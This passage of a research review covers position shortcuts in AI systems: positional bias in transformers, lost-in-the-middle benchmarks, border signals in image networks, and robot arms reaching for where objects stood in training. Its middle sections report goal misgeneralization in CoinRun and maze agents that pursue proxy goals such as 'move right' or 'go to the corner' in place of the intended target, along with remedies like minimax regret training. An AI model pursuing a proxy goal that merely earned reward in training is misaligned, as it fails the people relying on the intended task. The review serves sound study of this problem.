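where A_t contains the attention weights, I stands for each token keeping its own content, and λ_t is the weight of attention relative to the residual connection. Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives every token's share in the last one. The half-residual rows of the table are the special case in which λ_t is always one half. With a fixed λ_t like that, the first token still takes over eventually, but if the λ_t of successive layers shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, it never does.

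In their theory, at any finite depth, masking shifts influence towards the beginning, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. The proofs assume that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions, which was almost exactly true of the models they measured.

The researchers tested the theory on ten pretrained models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated λ_t from the relative size of the attention output and the residual content, predicted an influence profile, and compared it with the measured profile. The distance between two profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if all their influence is at opposite ends. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.60 with λ_t fixed at one half. For five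 of the models, they calculated the attention weights in the prediction from only the mask and the position encoding, without using the content of the text.

This is good evidence that architecture shapes influence in trained models, but weaker evidence about what architecture does by itself, because λ_t came from models that had already been trained. Chowdhury makes this objection to the theory, and the results from the untrained Qwen2 model partly address it. Neither account explains wrong answers. A token with little average influence can still be decisive when a question depends on it, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy for later work.

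*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measures individual layers and reports that the preference for recent words grows with depth while the preference for early words weakens. This is the opposite of what the attention-only theory would suggest.

Training matters as well. *Lost in the Middle*, the 2025 study of models trained on memory tasks, also tested two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes a list from left to right, favoured early items, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. In the transformers, disrupting attention sinks (early tokens that attract heavy attention whatever they mean) removed the preference for early items and harmed free recall, but left short-term recall intact. The early preference therefore seems to need both left-to-right processing and a task that makes it useful. Training can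 also override an inherited preference, as it mostly did in the rankings of Yu and colleagues' retrievers.

### Borders in image networks

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, but the borders still provide some information about position. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels extends past the image when its centre is on an edge pixel, and designers commonly fill the missing places with zeros, a practice called zero padding.

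Suppose the filter averages its nine pixels and every pixel of a plain white image has the value 1. The output is 1 in the interior, 6/9 along an edge and 4/9 in a corner, so it marks the border even though the image is the same everywhere. Each additional layer of this kind carries the mark one pixel further inwards. With enough layers, even units near the centre can receive information about their location.

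This kind of border signal made the height shortcut possible in Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with red and green blocks by giving the network information about location. The network used that information because height predicted the right label in training.

### Lost in the middle, then and now

The best-known position effect in language models is "lost in the middle", which Liu and colleagues described in 2023. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts that they gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. Accuracy was best when that document was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5, putting it in the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

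The effect is now much smaller in this kind of test. Li and colleagues tested eight models on 500 questions in each of four languages. Each question came with 20 documents, and the answer was in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The average position gap ranged from 2.2 points for GPT-5.2 to 8.0 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. In English, the range was 2.1 to 6.8. Most models still had a U-shaped accuracy curve, but a gap of 2 points is about ten questions out of 500, so some of the smallest gaps may be due to chance.

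Two DeepSeek models had flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined the cases where longer reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without it, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of these cases and had failed to identify the relevant document in another 27.7%.

Twenty documents take up little of the input that current models accept, and the pattern can change in longer inputs. *∞Bench* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, found no consistent relation between accuracy and the position of the answer. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They measured input length as a share of the context window, the longest input a model can take, and tested six models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed the relevant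 passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text.

The lost-in-the-middle effect was strongest in inputs that filled up to half of the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for information at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while the advantage of the end remained fairly stable. A model near its limit therefore does better the closer the information is to the end. This would explain why tests with very long inputs often did not show the U-shape.

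Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with a simpler one about a fact it depended on. When the model had retrieved the fact, position had little further effect on its reasoning. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in finding the information.

Architecture doesn't set a fixed limit on how well a model uses information at a given position, because further training can help. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows the model Hunyuan-A13B as it trains on long texts. At first, in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer a particularly low probability when the relevant sentence was 30 to 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank considerably as training went on.

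### When the question itself is in the middle

Those tests move the evidence, but *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole task. Its Context Rot Evaluation places a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long input, and varies the input's length and the kind of text around the problem. The table gives the accuracy of nine models when the surrounding text is about 64,000 tokens of other maths problems, with or without worked solutions.

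| Model | Solved problems: end | Solved problems: middle | Unsolved problems: end | Unsolved problems: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 92% | 4% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 84% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 82% | 34% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 82% |
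| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 96% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 64% |

Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so small differences mean little, but some of these drops are very large. They are also hard to interpret, because a model may answer the wrong problem when unsolved problems surround the target. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that confusion between questions might describe the result better than sensitivity to position.

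The effect was much smaller in their tests with unrelated encyclopedia and news text, which avoid most of that confusion. Three of the five older models stayed within 4 points of their end accuracy at every length. Qwen 2.5-7B lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, so at least one model does much worse in the middle even without competing questions. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at the longest length, but this may be chance.

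In inputs of 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought every model to within 4 points of its accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. With both copies in the middle, Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%, but Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92%. Qwen evidently needed a copy near the end, while repetition alone restored most of Kimi's accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, adding a copy at the end was not always enough. Qwen 2.5-7B reached 84%, compared with 94% when the problem appeared only at the end.

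Ordinary benchmark scores would show little of this. Zhang and colleagues audited 11 long-input benchmarks and found none that varied position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks. Needle-in-a-Haystack and RULER vary position systematically, but mainly to test retrieval. BABILong and LongReason partly control position in reasoning tasks, and InfiniteBench (also written ∞Bench) does so in some retrieval tasks. The other six do not control position. The companies behind the four newest models in the table also left long-context benchmarks out of their main results, which featured coding and agent tasks instead.

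### Answers at the end of a reasoning chain

Position also matters when a model reads a chain of reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to maths problems with correct steps but a wrong answer in the final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a model with 14 billion parameters and about 1% for one with 32 billion.

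When Garcia moved the wrong statement from the end of the chain to a header before the question, the model followed it 2% of the time, down from 59%. The move changed more than position, because the last line of a solution is normally the answer, while a number above the question may not look like one. Relying on the last line is often reasonable, but it is a mistake when that line contradicts the steps.

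The location of the answer can also mislead researchers who damage parts of a chain to learn which steps a model depends on. With Qwen 2.5-3B, errors in the last third of a chain lowered accuracy by 76 points when the chain ended with an explicit answer. After Garcia deleted only the answer statement, similar errors lowered accuracy by 4 points. The last third had seemed vital to the reasoning mainly because it contained the answer.

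### Objects on a grid

Models that take both images and text can be sensitive to an object's place in the picture. *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) put a single coloured shape in every cell of a 9 by 9 grid and asked five models about its properties. On whether the surface was matte or glossy, where guessing would score 50%, LLaVA-NeXT 13B's accuracy reached 81% near the centre and fell as low as 45% towards the corners.

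The same model had a different pattern for shape. It was weakest in the top corners, at 83% and 90%, and scored 100% in almost every lower cell. Rizzoli and colleagues suggest that it tends to attend to the last image tokens it receives. That might explain the shape results, but not why the model was most accurate on surfaces near the centre. Training data could explain that, since photographs often have their main object in the centre.

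Rizzoli and colleagues suspect that the shape pattern also comes from training data, specifically the data used to connect LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder to its language model. A smaller LLaVA-NeXT model had the same weakness in the top corners. Molmo, which started from the same image encoder but had its whole system trained further, recognised every shape in every cell.

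## Places mistaken for goals in games and mazes

The best-known position shortcut in a game-playing agent comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that lead to reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. The 100,000 computer-generated levels had different layouts, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

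In the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization. In training, going to the end of the level had earned exactly as much reward as going for the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin may be on its route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, and the rest include levels where it died or got stuck. For comparison, a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, without using any information from the screen, got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's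 advantage of 3.63 points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and found almost no influence. Their agent's average reward over 1,000 attempts was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible.

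When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead put the coin at a random place within the last fifth of each training level. Their agent collected coins throughout the level, including in parts where it had never seen one.

These agents may have learned to seek the coin, or to run right and grab the coin whenever it was close. The agent starts at the left, so nearly every coin is to its right and both rules would usually do well. Starting the agent to the right of the coin would distinguish the two rules.

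### A place or a direction

These tests can't show whether the original agent had learned to reach the end of the level or simply to move right, because both would look the same. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post based on a discussion at a summer school, mentions the second possibility in a footnote. It suggests telling the two apart by starting the agent somewhere other than the left edge, or by putting the end of the level somewhere other than the right edge.

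Langosco and colleagues ran a related test on the two parts of their agent. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's choices become more likely. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, so its estimates can conflict with the actor's choices without any visible effect.

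To examine the critic, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. To examine the actor, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an actor that followed the critic would have stopped just before it or come back.

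Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic in CoinRun learned different proxy goals, unintended goals that earned nearly the same reward in training as the intended one. They call the actor's rule, "move right", a directional proxy. They call the critic's preference for the wall a location proxy, and they put the maze agent described below in the same category.

The permeable wall rules out the wall itself as the agent's target, but the far right edge of the level was now beyond the wall, so an agent heading for that edge would also have gone through. A level that doubles back to the left could separate the two explanations. An agent that only moves right would get stuck at the turn, while one that seeks the end of the level would follow the path round.

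An agent that habitually moves right is using a position shortcut, but knowing where the goal was during training is not quite enough to predict where the agent will go.

Langosco and colleagues expect proxies such as this rule to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give feedback more often. The agent can move right by taking much the same action everywhere, but to seek the coin it must recognise a small object in many settings.

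The forum post also includes a guess that training is more likely to arrive at a simple goal, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and so more parameter settings produce it. The post's example compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which is bound to be more complex because it includes the first goal. A better comparison would be with just "get the coin". A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar question and predicts goals from training history.

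When running right always leads to the coin, an agent gains little from registering the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved performance. But when the agent's internal state determined whether it asked, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, which would explain why a coin in an unusual place didn't prompt a request.

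### The corner of the maze

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. A habit of pressing up and right is a less plausible explanation here than in CoinRun, because the route to the corner may lead down or left around walls. "Location proxy" therefore seems a fair description.

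The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in that corner, and made the region larger for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

CoinRun needed much less variety, since varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. This may be because almost any coin in CoinRun is near the agent's route to the right, while cheese in a maze can be down a side passage that leads away from the corner. An agent that heads for the usual place and grabs the target when it is close would then do much better in CoinRun than in a maze.

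In another version of the maze task, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position was no help and the agent learned to pursue a visible object. When researchers later gave the trained agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It had relied on colour more than shape, because the ambiguity in this training data was between those two features rather than between position and object.

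### What the maze agent represents

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents in detail. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. They tested the agent on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split, so the agent had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it is too simple to say that it mistook the corner for its goal.

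The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the point where the paths split. Using three such distances, the researchers predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. Both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese seemed to matter, although an efficient agent would consider only the steps. Mini and colleagues infer that the agent has more than one goal and that seeing cheese nearby prompts it to pursue the cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right square or the top right 2 by 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 corner.

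The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. To check whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly, though not only, through the location of the cheese. A second measure, the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all squares, gave a weaker result than the researchers expected, at 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place and 0.88% when it was in the same place.

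They could also redirect the agent by changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Setting a number in one of the 11 channels to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

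Mini and colleagues recorded how the layer's values changed when the top right corner of the maze became easier to reach. Adding this difference to the network's values made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. By contrast, subtracting the difference in values caused by cheese often made the agent behave as if there were no cheese, while adding it had no effect.

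The maze agent differs from the CoinRun agents that Trinh and colleagues studied because it represents its target, even though it sometimes passes it by. A test that records only whether an agent reaches the target can't distinguish these two kinds of agent. They may differ because the maze agent's training was more varied, with the cheese placed at different spots within a region instead of at a single spot.

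### When ordinary training accepts the corner

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of how many training levels need to have the target somewhere other than its usual place. A level is one situation, such as a maze with a fixed layout of walls, starting point and cheese. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less.

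Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a return on the intended goal that is more than a chosen amount C below the best possible. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, unless the cheese is on the only path to the corner, because the agent then collects it on the way.

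Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over the training levels but doesn't reach it exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

For example, suppose that reaching the cheese gives a return of 1 no matter how long it takes, and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, meaning that the cheese is not in the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner gets 1 in 99% of the levels and 0 in the rest, so its average return is 0.99, compared with a maximum of 1. If the tolerance is 0.02, training can end with this policy. If 5% of the levels are distinguishing, the policy's average return drops to 0.95 and training has to continue.

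| Policy | Return, 1% of levels distinguishing | Return, 5% distinguishing | Return, all distinguishing | Worst shortfall in any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

A similar argument holds in general. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is best for the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, that loss is within the tolerance ε. If a share β of the levels after training is distinguishing, some such policy falls more than βC short of the best return. The danger is greatest when α is near 0 and β is near 1, because training then almost never penalises a failure that is common in use.

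The theorem shows that ordinary training can produce a policy that seeks the corner. Whether it does also depends on which of the acceptable policies is easier to learn, which the theory doesn't cover. Engineers also can't look up ε for a given training run, so they still need experiments to find a safe share of distinguishing levels.

### Training on the worst levels

The corner-seeker does well on average because the levels where it fails are rare. Minimax regret training judges a policy by its worst levels instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best possible return and the policy's own return V:

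G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary, which is a separate part of the training system, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels. In the example, the corner-seeker has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 in a distinguishing level. The adversary would therefore choose only distinguishing levels, and the corner-seeker would be far outside any small tolerance.

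An adversary that looked for low returns instead could choose mazes where walls block every path to the cheese. Every policy earns nothing there, so the regret is 0 and the agent would have nothing to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of training, if it works as intended, prevents goal misgeneralization. In the basic version of the theory, the agent can see the whole level, so a perfect policy would have no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training, so its return there is within ε of the best possible. If the agent can see only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, so the guarantee is weaker.

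Designers don't need to know the proxy goal in advance, an advantage over Ko and colleagues' remedy for question answering, which required knowing that the answers were in the first sentence. But the guarantee holds only if they can train the agent, for instance in a simulator, on the levels the adversary finds that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. The reward must still be correct on those levels, and the levels the agent meets later must be among those the adversary could have chosen. It is easy to move cheese in a simulated maze and check whether the agent reached it, but either could be difficult in a less controlled setting.

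The researchers tested the method in small grid mazes, this time with the top left corner as the training place. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from the mix, produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to make a large difference, so the share needed evidently depends on the task.

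Prioritised level replay, one form of regret training, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL, another form, also makes small random changes to stored levels and adds the results to the store. Every regret-based method that the researchers tested led to the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with smaller shares. The best combination, ACCEL with exact calculations of the highest possible return, worked at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000.

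The exact regret calculations use a program that solves each maze, which would not be available for most real tasks. A more practical method estimates the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent has achieved there. Prioritised replay with this estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods. All the methods except the best combination stopped working below some share of distinguishing levels, because the adversary found too few of these levels to store. The researchers also tested one maze with the cheese in 122 different places. The agent succeeded in more of these places with better methods and with larger shares of distinguishing levels.

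When there were no distinguishing levels in training, replay couldn't find any. ACCEL couldn't create them either in the main experiments, because the researchers didn't let it turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When they lifted this restriction, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the share of distinguishing levels was set to zero.

The practical estimate failed more seriously in a task with keys and chests, where the agent earned reward only for opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key was no longer useful. The agent rarely achieved a high return in those levels by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. The proxy goal here was collecting keys rather than reaching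 a place, but the same problem could arise when a target is moved to a spot the agent seldom reaches by accident.

### Concept extrapolation on CoinRun

Regret training needs correct rewards in levels where the target has moved. Armstrong and colleagues claim to have solved the CoinRun problem without such rewards, with a method they call concept extrapolation. The method identifies different goals that fit the training rewards, then uses new situations to distinguish between them.

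Their agent first explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It moved mainly right and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person could look at two images, each showing a situation to which one candidate gave a high reward, and choose the correct one. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

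The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, the prudent agent in 65.42%, and the agent with the human choice in 71.70%. One level gave better evidence than the score that the agent with the human choice pursued the coin. The standard agent stayed at the right-hand wall in that level, but this agent turned back for the coin, which a rule of running right and grabbing nearby coins would not explain.

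"Solved" still overstates the result. The agent failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent trained on true rewards in such levels, so it is unclear how many failures came from a wrong goal and how many from difficult levels. They tested the method on only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily find out how it arrived at the right two candidates. The method also requires images from levels where the coin has moved. In a task where more features coincide with the target, it might produce a longer list of candidates, and a single choice between two images would help only if one of them represented the intended goal.

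## Robots that reach for where an object used to be

Many robot arms learn by copying people, unlike game agents, which learn from reward. These arms can still pick up the same kind of shortcut and reach for where an object usually is, even after someone has moved it. The best evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

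### Learning from demonstrations

Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, which has already learned to match words to things in pictures. They add a part that produces movements and train the model on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the arm through a task. For each moment of a recording, the model predicts the next few movements from the camera images and the instruction, and training brings these predictions closer to what the person did.

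The training error depends only on the robot's movements. If a carton of milk stands in the same place in every demonstration, going to that place and going to the carton are the same movement. So a model that has learned only the place has as low an error as one that can find the carton.

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, has this weakness. Its tasks are simulated household chores, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and putting it in a basket. The standard version has four suites of ten tasks (Object, Spatial, Goal and Long), with 50 human demonstrations and 50 test trials per task. Scores are now close to the maximum. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Which*, list 96.9% for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and 98.9% for their own model.

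Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's tests use the same instructions, surroundings, objects and definitions of success as its training tasks. Only the starting arrangement changes, by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore do well by repeating familiar movements with slight corrections.

### When the objects move

Zhou and colleagues first made simple changes to a task in which a robot arm picks up a bottle of salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the arm's movement.

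They then built a benchmark, also called LIBERO-PRO, that changes one aspect of the standard tasks at a time. Its Position test swaps the positions of an object in the task and another object but keeps the instruction the same. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks did far worse on this test. In the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, while its predecessor π0 and another model, OpenVLA, never succeeded.

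Zhou and colleagues also moved the target progressively farther. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 "units", and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) used the benchmark's files to work out that these distances are 14 and 28 cm.

LIBERO-PRO's overall score partly hides the collapse because it also includes tests that change the objects' appearance or the wording of the instruction, which a model can still pass by repeating its training movements. Singh and Kanjilal note that OpenVLA scores 52% overall, although it solves none of the tasks with moved objects.

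### Why LIBERO-Plus gives a milder picture

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark from the same month, suggests a much smaller problem. It tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including one called Layout. Changing the layout lowered π0's success rate from 94.2% to 70.4% and OpenVLA-OFT's (an improved version of OpenVLA) from 97.1% to 77.1%. In the more recent comparison in *Beyond Which*, π0.5 scores 87.0% on Layout.

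The difference arises mainly because Layout combines two changes, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene and moving the target. Some of its tasks make only the first change. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, the added objects had little effect on five of the models, including π0, but moving the target lowered success considerably. They concluded that the models had a positional bias and might have learned where the targets were without learning what they were.

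The target also moves differently in the two benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus preserves relations between objects, so a bowl next to a cookie box stays next to it, which probably keeps many of the moves short. In LIBERO-PRO's Object suite, the exchange moves the target by 18 to 38 cm and puts another object in its old place, so an arm that goes to the old place will pick up the wrong object.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six VLAs on both benchmarks and recorded which object each arm tried to grasp first. In the Layout tasks, the arms tried to grasp the correct object first in 88 to 95% of trials. In the Position test of the Object suite, five of the models did so in at most 1% of trials, and π0.5 did so in 22%.

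However, a low success score doesn't always mean that the arm reached for the old place. In the Position test of the Spatial suite, π0 grasped the right bowl in 90% of trials but completed the task in only 8%, so most of those failures must have had a cause other than reaching for the old place.

### Following the scene or the instruction

To find out why a robot arm goes to an object's old location, Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed and which object was nearest. They call it a reach if that object was the requested one. This distinguishes an arm that goes to the wrong place from one that finds the right object but drops it.

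The Position test alone can't identify the cause. Suppose the soup always stood at place A in training, and the arm always picked up the soup in this scene. The researchers then swap the soup with another object and ask for the soup. If the arm goes to A, the familiar scene or the word "soup" may have triggered the movement.

A second test, called Task-paired, separates these explanations. The scene stays as it was in training, but the instruction names a different object in it, such as the butter. In the demonstrations for the butter task, the butter stood at place B, but in this scene it stands at place C. An arm that follows the scene goes to A, an arm that has linked the word "butter" to a place goes to B, and an arm that uses the object's current location goes to C.

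The table shows where the grippers first closed, as a percentage of trials on five tasks from the Object suite. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA had 100 trials per test, and the others had 200. The remaining trials ended elsewhere.

| Model | Position: moved object | Position: its training place | Task-paired: place for the scene's usual task (A) | Task-paired: requested object's training place (B) | Task-paired: requested object (C) |
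|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

The first five models look almost identical in the Position test, but the Task-paired test separates them. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly have a scene shortcut, where the arm carries out the scene's usual task whatever the instruction is. This agrees with Fei and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with a normal one. The three π models mostly have an instruction shortcut, where the arm goes to the place the named object occupied in training.

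Both are position shortcuts, but different tests expose them. Changing the instruction exposes a scene shortcut, because the arm still moves as it did before. With an instruction shortcut, the arm does change course, so a researcher who ran only this test might think that the model was finding the object.

### Whether the model can locate the object

A robot arm might return to an object's old position because its model can't find the object at all. Training on robot data can weaken the visual abilities that a VLA gets from its vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of this by measuring how strongly the models' attention linked the words for an object to the part of the image that showed it.

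When researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new location rose from 0 to 30% in π0.5. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the name to the object averaged 6.4 times its attention to an average part of the image. In π0 and π0-FAST, the object received about as much attention as an average part of the image.

All three models started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention did follow moved objects. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this ability after general robot training, before any training on LIBERO. So although all three models fail the Position test, π0.5 has information about the object's new location, while the other two apparently lack it.

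Attention shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the arm. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested for that effect by blocking parts of the network.

### Cutting the two pathways

The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. In the grounding pathway, the tokens that represent the image take in information from the instruction, and the tokens that represent the planned movements then take in information from the image tokens. This route can connect an object's name with its current location. In the direct pathway, the movement tokens attend directly to the instruction.

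Zhang and colleagues blocked one pathway at a time by setting the relevant attention to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction. If the grounding pathway helps the arm find a moved object, blocking it should reduce the number of reaches toward the object. If the direct pathway pulls the arm to a remembered place, blocking it should increase that number.

They counted reaches more strictly than in the previous test. In two of the five tasks, the exchange puts the target where other tasks had their targets in training. The arm could arrive at the target there just by repeating a movement from training, so these cases don't count as reaches in the following table, which shows the gripper's first closings in 200 trials.

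| π0.5 in the Position test | Moved object | Its training place | Second habitual place | Elsewhere | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 reaches, so information about the object's location does guide the arm. Blocking the direct pathway raised the number of reaches to 64 and roughly halved how often the gripper closed at the training place. The number of completed tasks rose even more, from 15 to 81, partly because it includes cases where the target was at the second habitual place.

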